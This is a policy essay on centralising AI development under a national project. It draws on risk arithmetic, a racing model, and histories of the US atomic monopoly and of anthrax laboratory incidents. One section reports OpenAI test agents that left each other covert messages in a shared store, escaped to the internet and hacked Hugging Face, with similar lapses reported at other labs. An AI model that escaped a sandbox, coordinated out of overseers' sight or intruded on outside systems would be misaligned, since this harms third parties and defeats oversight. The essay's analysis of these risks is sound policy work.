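The accident argument for an exemption also supports a single project, because there would be fewer builders, no domestic rival to beat to market, and better protection against theft. Merging the laboratories would also pool their researchers and computing power, which could put the country far enough ahead of China to keep its lead even if it delayed a system that failed a test.

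In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that a US national project could impose safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under lightly regulated companies, but they rate the risk of losing control as high under both. In their view, centralisation keeps dangerous systems away from terrorists but does not make the systems themselves safer.

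An example with invented figures shows how the risk of a serious accident depends on the number of projects. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of such an accident per year, independently of the others. The chance that five projects all avoid an accident in a given year is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one accident is 9.6%.

| Projects, each with a 2% yearly risk | Chance of at least one serious accident |
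|---|---|
| Five American | 9.6% |
| One American | 2% |
| Five private American and one government | 11.4% |
| Five American and two foreign | 13.2% |
| One American and two foreign | 5.9% |

Merging the five American projects into one cuts the total risk by 7.6 percentage points, to 2%, if there are no foreign projects. If two foreign projects continue, the merger still lowers the risk, but the remaining risk is almost three times as high.

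The example also assumes that accidents are independent. If all five laboratories train their systems in the same way and share one hidden flaw, they might all fail together or all be fine. The combined risk would then be 2%, the same as for one project, so merging them would not make an accident less likely. A more realistic case mixes shared and separate risks. If a shared flaw causes an accident with a probability of 1%, and each project has a further 1% risk of its own, the total risk is about 5.9% with five projects and 2% with one. Merging then reduces the risk by roughly half as much as it would if accidents were fully independent.

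The merged project also might not stay at the old level of risk. If its yearly risk rose above 9.6%, about five times the old level, it would be more dangerous than the five projects it replaced combined. That is a large increase, but the merged project would have the computing power of several laboratories and could train larger systems sooner than any of them. The case for it therefore depends on whether it would be nearly as careful as an average private laboratory, and there is now some evidence about how careful those laboratories are.

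### The escape at OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Sanders and Casar cited the same escape in support of their bill. In May, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store, and on 26 May one reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May. The managers who dealt with an outage of the same store in early July did not know what the messages meant, so they rebuilt the store and resumed testing. The agents reached the internet again the day the store reopened.

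The agents were working on a set of 898 hacking problems, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Some agents got stuck and began looking for answers on other companies' computers. Hugging Face said it first detected the intrusion on 16 July, according to HRD's *OpenAI's AI agents went rogue, hacked a tech startup during testing*. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later.

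OpenAI attributes the behaviour to cheating that training had rewarded, to agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and to habits of cooperation that agents probably picked up in training. A national project that hired the same researchers and used the same methods would start with the same problems. Any large organisation could also fail to pass on a warning like the one from May, and a classified one restricts what people may tell each other.

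Anthropic and Meta acknowledged similar lapses, in which their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also reported incidents in tests that outside organisations ran on its models, including the British government's AI Security Institute. Three companies and a state body had trouble with the same kind of task, which looks more like a shared flaw than unrelated bad luck. If so, the mixed case in the worked example is closer to reality than the independent one, and the benefit of merging is smaller.

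OpenAI reacted despite commercial pressure. It quarantined the model, delayed its largest training runs, and published a technical report alongside an independent one from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. But it slowed down only after the agents had done the damage, and a supporter of a national project would want someone who could slow down before that happened.

### A model of racing teams

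*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to study how competition affects caution. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

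A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more to the team than a rival's win, so its expected gain is *esε*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

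That supports merging, but the risk depends on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so more enmity can cancel out the benefit of having fewer teams. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 face the same risk as two governments with an enmity of 1, because *en* = 2 in both cases. A national project might not reduce the risk if it turned a contest between companies into one between the US and Chinese governments.

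When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, where skill matters much more than cutting corners, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 3.0% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this version of the model, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. At *μ* = 1, with *e* unchanged, the risk instead rises from 56% for two teams to 72% for five.

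Information about rivals usually raises the risk. For two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) at *μ* = 2, the risk is zero if neither knows any capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take chances. Two governments with good spies would be closest to the case where each knows both capabilities. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, knowing both can be safer than knowing only one's own.

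The model measures only the danger from cutting corners. It assumes that full precautions always work, so a team with no competitors would be perfectly safe. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, a monopoly could have a disaster even with every precaution. In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents caused harm although no team had won. The model also gives the teams no way to agree to stop.

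### Security, time and outside critics

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if Western governments merged their laboratories. One project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it would also attract earlier and more determined attacks. Forethought thinks centralisation would protect AI better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to mount serious attacks and would have a stronger motive. Katzke and Futerman point out that the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. The government could also provide or require strong protection at several companies without merging them. Forethought sees no reason in principle why that would fail, though it admits that its authors are not security experts.

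The project would need a sufficient lead to have time to be careful. Pooling computing power could lengthen the lead, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could shorten it. If China responded by centralising too, the lead might not change. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also struggle to justify a pause to voters. Rendall and colleagues question whether the US government would want to use its lead for safety, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global AI dominance and has shown little concern about keeping superintelligence under control.

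Katzke and Futerman have a more basic objection to the "healthy lead". A decisive military advantage requires AI to improve so fast that rivals have no time to catch up. But researchers are also most likely to lose control during rapid improvement, since methods that worked on last month's system may not work on this month's. A supporter can reply that this is when a lead is most useful, because only a country well ahead can stop and check its systems without being overtaken. That is true if the leader can see the jump in capability coming, but a year's lead won't help much if the first sign is a system that has already escaped.

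The clearest loss from a single national project would be outside criticism. Competing laboratories examine each other's systems, publish safety research partly to look responsible, and employ experts who could recognise a hidden problem elsewhere. Forethought argues that a single project would have fewer such people around it, which would make a secret loyalty easier to hide. After the July escape, Hugging Face's chief executive said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", HRD reported. A secret government project would have the same weakness, and it might also have the legal power to keep a victim quiet, which OpenAI did not. Some secrecy would be useful because publishing the details of a dangerous system helps people copy it, but independent experts with security clearances could examine a system without publishing those details.

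Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. It doubts that a merger would make AI itself much less dangerous, and expects that regulation could control the worst racing between Western companies. Its authors put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and say a higher estimate might change their minds. Barnett and Scher think such a catastrophe is the likely result of building superintelligence soon, but they also reject a national project and want an international halt instead.

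### The alarm abroad

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project cannot both succeed and stay safe from attack. If Chinese spies can steal the project's work, the United States loses its lead. If they can't, China faces an opponent that may soon be able to disarm it, and might attack the data centres while it still can. Concentrating the work at a few secure sites would make such an attack easier. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

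Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing but are less sure it would lead to war. Leaders, they argue, may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power is hard to imagine attacking another over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack becomes more plausible if one side can see the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They also find little sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence. This weakens both the prediction of war and the argument for the project, whose main justification is the claim that China is racing.

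China could respond with a crash programme of its own rather than an attack. In the worked example, one American and two foreign projects had a combined yearly risk of 5.9%, down from 13.2% before the merger. If alarm at the American project led the foreign projects to take more chances, and the yearly risk from each rose from 2% to 5.9%, the total would return to 13.2% even though the American project was as careful as before.

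Aschenbrenner's side can reply that China may build superintelligence whatever the United States does. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state which believed this would race, even at considerable risk to itself, but they deny that both states racing is the only stable outcome. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be more than one in two, and if it were worth more than 10, the state would always do better by racing. Nobody knows how much Chinese or American leaders think racing alone is worth. But if Washington announced a national project as a race, Beijing would think the United States less likely to hold back.

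## The American atomic monopoly after 1946

After the Second World War, the United States treated the Manhattan Project's work roughly as a ban with a government exemption would treat AI. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* moved the Army's bomb programme to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made most of the same work a crime for anyone else. The government's monopoly on nuclear weapons has lasted eighty years, and its record includes both accidents and successes.

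### What the Act forbade

Only the Commission could own a plant for producing plutonium or enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It also took ownership of all such material in the country and had to compensate anyone who already held some. People who possessed the material or built an atomic weapon without permission faced up to five years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if they meant to injure the United States.

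The Sanders and Casar bill does not make clear whether "person" includes federal agencies. The 1946 Act defined the word to include "the United States or any agency thereof", and excluded only the Commission and its staff when doing authorised work. The ban therefore applied to the Army and the Navy, which could have atomic weapons only if the President directed the Commission to supply them or to let them make their own. The President also had to approve weapons production at least once a year. An AI law could copy this definition so that exempting one agency would not exempt all the others.

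The separation between the agency that made the bombs and the forces that would use them did not last, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. Congress had written detailed rules for making the bomb, but according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Act contained no rule on who could order its use, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's authority to do so. Truman reserved the decision for himself, and later Presidents kept it.

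### Secret by default

The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. Information left the category only if the Commission decided that publishing it was safe. Unlike ordinary government secrets, restricted data did not need an official to classify it, so a bomb design that a physicist worked out at home, without ever seeing a government document, would have been secret from the start.

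Lawyers later called this doctrine "born secret". An earlier version of the bill called for releasing nuclear information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but Congress tightened it after news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The doctrine's one serious test in court came in 1979, when a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech.

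Secrecy also limited who could object. In October 1949 the Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists established by the Act, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead three months later, after a debate the public barely knew about. In 1954 the Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had chaired the panel, partly because he had opposed the bomb. Oppenheimer could still teach physics, but although he was a leading expert on nuclear weapons, he could no longer advise on them, because the law allowed no work on them outside the government's programme. The Energy Department voided the Commission's decision in 2022, long after his death.

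### Who ran the plants and who checked them

When the Commission took over in January 1947, it inherited about 3,950 government workers and 37,800 contractor employees. General Electric ran Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and Dow Chemical later ran Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver that made the plutonium cores of bombs. The companies did not own the plants or the plutonium, and the Act required their contracts to provide for frequent inspection by the Commission. This gave the state firm control over its contractors, but the inspectors worked for the same agency that set the production targets and wrote the safety standards.

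Congress did create an overseer outside the executive. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it could compel testimony, hire its own experts and handle all legislation on atomic energy. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share some restricted data with other countries, under conditions that included informing the Joint Committee.

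Few congressional committees have had as much power over an agency as the Joint Committee, which mostly used that power to press for the hydrogen bomb, a larger stockpile and faster development of nuclear power. Members who spent years specialising in the subject, in secret sessions with the people running the programme, tended to become advocates for it. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

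### Why Congress let companies in

The ban on private reactors lasted eight years. American manufacturers and electric utilities wanted to build them, President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and some members of Congress feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead in nuclear power. In the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, Congress declared atomic energy "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes" and allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence. The government owned the fuel until 1964, and it kept its monopoly on weapons.

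Insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents, so in 1957 Congress capped liability at $560 million per accident and promised public money for most of that sum. The U.S. Code still lists encouraging the nuclear industry as one of the reasons for limiting liability. Aguirre would instead use unlimited liability to discourage companies from building dangerous AI.

The Commission already regulated its own plants, and the 1954 Act gave it a second conflict of interest by requiring it to both promote and license a private industry. In 1956 its reactor safety advisers reported that they lacked the evidence to say a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Commission withheld their report and approved construction. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, objected, and Congress made such reports public the following year. The reactor partly melted down in 1966, though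 nobody was hurt.

Congress split up the Commission in 1974 to end this conflict, as three House Democrats reminded the Energy Secretary in a letter described in the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025). A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed commercial reactors but had no authority over the weapons plants, which went to another new agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. The plants therefore remained self-regulated.

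### What happened at the plants

On 2 and 3 December 1949, operators at Hanford dissolved about a ton of uranium fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, much less than usual, and did not filter the gas that came off. The Air Force wanted to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The test, known as the Green Run, released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, which can cause thyroid cancer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released about 20 curies. Local people found out about the Green Run in 1986, when the Energy Department released thousands of pages of old records. Hanford's ordinary work had released far more of the same iodine, close to 700,000 curies between 1944 and 1947, also without a public warning.

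The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994, reported in October 1995. It identified nearly 4,000 experiments that the federal government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974. In one, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body excretes it. With one possible exception, the patients did not know. The Manhattan Project began the injections, and doctors gave the last one in July 1947, under the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission also paid for experiments between 1963 and 1973 in which researchers irradiated the testicles of 131 prisoners in Oregon and Washington.

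The committee thought that most of the experiments used doses too small to have harmed anyone. It also found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In April 1947 a Commission official ordered staff not to release documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The Act allowed secrecy to protect national security, but nobody outside the Commission could check that this was why a document was kept secret.

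The committee's findings on uranium miners may matter more than those on the experiments. At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer from breathing radon, which better ventilation would have reduced. The Commission was the only lawful buyer of uranium and could have required ventilation in its contracts, but it maintained that mine safety was not its responsibility.

The deadliest American reactor accident also happened in the government's own programme. On 3 January 1961, three military operators were working on SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho that a contractor ran for the Commission. One of them lifted the central control rod about 20 inches, when the job required about four. The reactor's power surged within a fraction of a second, and the explosion killed all three. Because of the reactor's design, moving one rod was enough to cause this. Operators knew that rods had been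 sticking and that strips of boron, which damp the reaction, were breaking off inside the core. SL-1 needed no licence, because the licensing rules of the 1954 Act did not cover the Commission's own reactors.

Rocky Flats had two major plutonium fires, on 11 September 1957 and 11 May 1969. Both began in glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The 1957 fire burned through the filters and sent plutonium up the stack, but the Commission did not warn people living nearby. After the 1969 fire, independent scientists tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium, most of it from leaking waste drums and the earlier fire. The Commission then confirmed the contamination. An outsider with the right equipment can detect plutonium in soil even if the plant is secret.

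On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell International, the plant's contractor by then, pleaded guilty to ten such crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged nobody at the Energy Department, although Rockwell argued that the department had known about its practices. If the government had run the plant with its own staff, prosecutors would not have had a defendant they could take to court.

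The cost of nuclear weapons production is still growing. In recent years the Energy Department has reported an environmental liability of more than $500 billion, most of it for Cold War weapons sites. Public News Service (2020) reported that Hanford alone had more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. A separate programme for sick nuclear weapons workers, which Congress created in 2000, has paid out more than $20 billion.

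A private owner might have handled plutonium no better in the 1950s, when ordinary factories also polluted heavily. But a chemical company that deliberately released poison over a town could not have made it a crime to reveal the test data. The monopoly also excluded the usual outsiders, such as insurers and licensing officials, who might have stopped some of this earlier.

### How outside oversight began

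The weapons plants regulated their own safety for more than forty years. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) attributes this to the government's wish to maximise production during the Cold War. The courts were the first to interfere, in 1984, when a federal judge in Tennessee ruled that a weapons plant at Oak Ridge had to obey the federal hazardous waste law. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations, because Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity. Congress waived it for hazardous waste later that year.

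State governments have had real power over the plants since then. The Department of Energy's *Hanford Requests State Support for Accelerated Nuclear Cleanup* (2026) sets out a treatment plan that depends on permit changes, which Washington State can refuse. A state environmental agency is more independent than any federal inspector because it does not answer to the President.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee nuclear safety. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents had made lawmakers doubt that the Department of Energy could be trusted to check its own safety. The Board has about 110 staff and five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. It covers roughly 100 facilities at ten sites and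 has resident inspectors at five of them.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can investigate, hold hearings, demand reports and publish formal recommendations, but it cannot issue regulations, fine anyone or shut down a plant. The Energy Secretary must answer its recommendations in writing but may reject them. Sosson (2026), in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, told an Energy Department audience that the law still describes the Secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants. The Board's influence therefore depends on publicity and on its right to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary for its work.

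### The Safety Board in 2025 and 2026

The Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when its chair's term ended and left two members. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that it has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since October 2025. Staff still inspect the plants, but without a quorum the Board cannot hold hearings or make formal recommendations, according to GAO. The White House has not nominated enough people to restore the quorum. GAO also describes reviews from 2018 that blamed feuding members for the Board's declining effectiveness.

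The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access then began to shrink. In July 2025 it told Congress that the Energy Department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months. A year later, it reported eight explicit denials and called its access problems the worst in its history. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, the board could not complete a review of the electrical testers, which could send a stray current into a nuclear explosive if faulty.

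The Energy Department and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board disagree about who decides what the Board needs to see. In a March 2026 memorandum, department officials asserted that the Secretary can refuse requests outside the Board's jurisdiction. The Board replied in a letter to the Secretary that the law leaves this judgement to the Board, and lets the Secretary turn away only individuals who lack a clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The department's staff also withheld documents as internal or "pre-decisional". The Board has the better argument on safety, even if a court found some merit in the department's reading, because an overseer that sees only final decisions can't do much to prevent an accident. The Board's main remedy is to complain to Congress, which it did in July. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't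 get full access* that the Board still lacked full access to the Nevada test site.

Meanwhile the department is making more plutonium cores and loosening its rules. Under "Project Velocity", announced in August 2026, it revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. The department calls this a move from procedural compliance to accountability for results. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors had drafted the new wording. Some evidence already suggests that the old rules were not enough. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, reported that, according to the federal safety board, a June fire was the fourth preventable one at Los Alamos's plutonium facility since 2023. Most of the facility's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require,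 57 years after the second Rocky Flats fire.

The Board could no longer work once the President left seats empty and the department stopped answering letters, even though no law had abolished it or reduced its powers. A law creating a similar board for an exempt AI programme would need to specify what happens when seats are vacant or access is refused. For instance, it could suspend the programme's authority to train new systems until the board could work again.

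### No accidental explosion, and only nine nuclear states

A defender of the monopoly can point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one from exploding. When bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in some of their bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Designers had made sure that a detonation starting at one point in the explosives would not set off a nuclear one.

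Features of the state programme deserve some of the credit. From 1952 the Commission paid for two rival design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, which could criticise each other's weapons in secret. Funding rival laboratories is a way to keep some competition inside a monopoly. The Joint Committee also helped. In 1960 its members visited NATO bases and found American bombs on foreign aircraft with a lone American sentry guarding them. Their alarm helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks for such weapons in 1962.

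It is harder to credit the ban on private ownership with preventing accidental nuclear explosions. Every country with nuclear weapons has kept them under state control, so there is no private arsenal to compare. The absence of such explosions is also partly due to physics, because a bomb produces a nuclear explosion only if many things happen in the right order within microseconds, and most malfunctions don't meet that condition. Luck played some part too, since a nuclear explosion in the accident at Goldsboro would have changed the verdict on the whole programme.

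The slow spread of nuclear weapons is the other success. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The domestic monopoly contributed because the 1946 Act also banned private involvement in producing bomb material abroad, which stopped American companies from selling bomb plants to other countries. But the monopoly failed to keep the secret from the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949 with help from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the wartime project. It also gave Britain a reason to build its own bomb, because the Act cut off a wartime ally from American research. International measures probably did more to slow the spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 brought inspections, and American security guarantees and pressure led South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programmes. But the later opening of civilian trade helped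 India build a bomb, since its first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and hard to make, and they can be weighed. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they know how large a loss they need to catch. Even so, in 1965 the Commission found that a private fuel company in Pennsylvania could not account for about 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and nobody has established for certain where it all went.

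A trained AI system is a file, so a thief can copy it without leaving a gap in the inventory, as stolen plutonium would. The nearest equivalent to plutonium is the advanced chips used to train these systems, which are also scarce and countable. But chips have many lawful uses, and running a finished system takes far fewer of them than training it. Controls on chips could slow a new builder much more easily than they could recover a stolen model.

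The politics would be harder as well. In 1946 the government already owned nearly everything it was about to monopolise, and there was no nuclear industry to object. Today private companies own the leading AI systems and earn money from them. Under a law modelled on the 1946 Act, the government would have to take these systems and pay for them, or order the companies to destroy them. Congress gave up the monopoly on reactors after eight years because industry wanted to build them, even though no reactor had yet sold electricity commercially. The demand for autonomous AI is likely to be stronger.

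The atomic programme also needed tens of thousands of workers, and some of them reported problems. An engineer whom Rockwell had laid off gave the FBI information before the raid on Rocky Flats, and the Safety Board's latest formal investigation at Pantex began with allegations from workers there. An AI programme that automated most of its own work would have far fewer people who could report problems.

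## State biological weapons laboratories and their accidents

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as weapons for spreading them. It permits work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a government may keep dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments.

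Two cases bear on whether confining research on biological weapons agents to state laboratories prevents accidents and misuse by insiders. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and the FBI concluded that the sender worked at an army laboratory that did permitted protective research.

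### How the Soviet programme grew after the treaty

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge secret expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, an organisation that operated under civilian cover.

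The convention bound the Soviet state, but nobody had the right to check whether it complied. Britain's original draft included on-site inspections and a ban on research, and the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded member countries that there is still no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

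Secrecy also let American officials work against their own government's policy. After President Nixon ended the American weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the work was continuing. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971. Leitenberg thinks the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty, although he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers available to him.

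In 1937, the deputy director of the Soviet programme's main institute unknowingly infected himself, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). All three died, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island. By 1979, however, the military was running a biological laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people.

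### Tracing the Sverdlovsk release

The KGB had confiscated the hospital records of the outbreak, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed it from other sources in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They visited the city in 1992 and 1993, interviewed survivors and bereaved families, read gravestones and studied notes from 42 autopsies. They also had a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They removed three people whose preserved autopsy samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which gave a count of 66 deaths. They identified 11 survivors.

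Meselson and colleagues then worked out where the victims had been. They knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked. Of these, 57 had probably spent their days in a narrow zone that ran about 4 kilometres from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in the zone. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

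Five patients who lived and worked outside the zone helped to date the release, because they had attended military reserve classes at an army base inside it. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first recorded victim fell ill on 4 April. Records from the city's airport show that 2 April was the only day in that period when the wind blew along the zone. It blew in that direction in fewer than 2% of the readings for the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax escaped from the military laboratory on 2 April.

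This is strong evidence of where and when the release happened, but it can't show what the laboratory was doing. Meselson and colleagues estimated that only a small amount had escaped, so the laboratory could have been doing permitted defensive research. American intelligence analysts thought the release was far larger, and a former deputy head of Biopreparat said the site produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Wampler and Blanton (2001) report in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* that people involved in the programme later disclosed the release happened because maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

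### Thirteen years of denial

According to Dawn, the military did not tell civilian authorities what had happened. The Atomic Energy Commission had likewise told nobody near Hanford about the Green Run. At least 14 victims had died by the time tests identified anthrax on 11 April, going by the dates Meselson and colleagues collected. Most victims with a recorded date of onset fell ill more than a week after the release, so a prompt warning would have given doctors time to protect some of them. Local health workers vaccinated roughly 47,000 people from mid-April, but they also worked against the wrong source of infection, with posters about uninspected meat and checkpoints where officials burned it.

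In 1980 the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Soviet doctors repeated this in the United States in 1988. Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, found their account plausible and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. American intelligence analysts had rejected the story from the start, partly because satellite images showed roadblocks and decontamination trucks, but they could not prove their own version in public. According to Wampler and Blanton, Meselson had reviewed the analysts' reports at the CIA's request, but he distrusted the mostly second-hand sources, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Moscow did not let Meselson investigate in the city until 1992, and his findings there changed his mind.

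Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly acknowledged the military's responsibility in May 1992, thirteen years after the release. He had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. A Russian general still denied the accident in 1998, and Zilinskas writes that officials under Vladimir Putin have described the whole Soviet programme as defensive.

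Kremlin papers show how hard it was for Soviet officials to correct their government's account of the accident. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, describes a draft resolution from January 1990 in which the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Two Central Committee staff members complained that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" such information, although he had sent the draft to only 15 people.

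Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme and denied it to Western leaders, but Leitenberg adds that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev too. The secrecy that hid the programme from foreigners also made it harder for him to control. Western governments finally got detailed evidence from a defector, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who reached Britain in October 1989.

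According to Yeltsin, the head of the KGB asked the defence minister to scrap the Sverdlovsk facilities after the accident there caused an outbreak, but the laboratories moved to another region and continued their work. Yeltsin later promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, but they kept their jobs. Leitenberg reported that Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors in 2014.

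### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax to two US senators and several media organisations, with notes worded to suggest Islamist terrorism. Five people died and 17 others fell ill, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Two of the dead worked at a Washington post office that had handled some of the anthrax letters. About 10,000 other people took antibiotics as a precaution.

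After a seven-year investigation, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, had sent the anthrax letters alone. Investigators traced the anthrax to a flask he looked after. They also found that he had worked alone in the laboratory at night shortly before each mailing and could not convincingly explain why. They thought he had a motive, because his anthrax vaccine programme was failing before the attacks and revived after them. Ivins denied involvement. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

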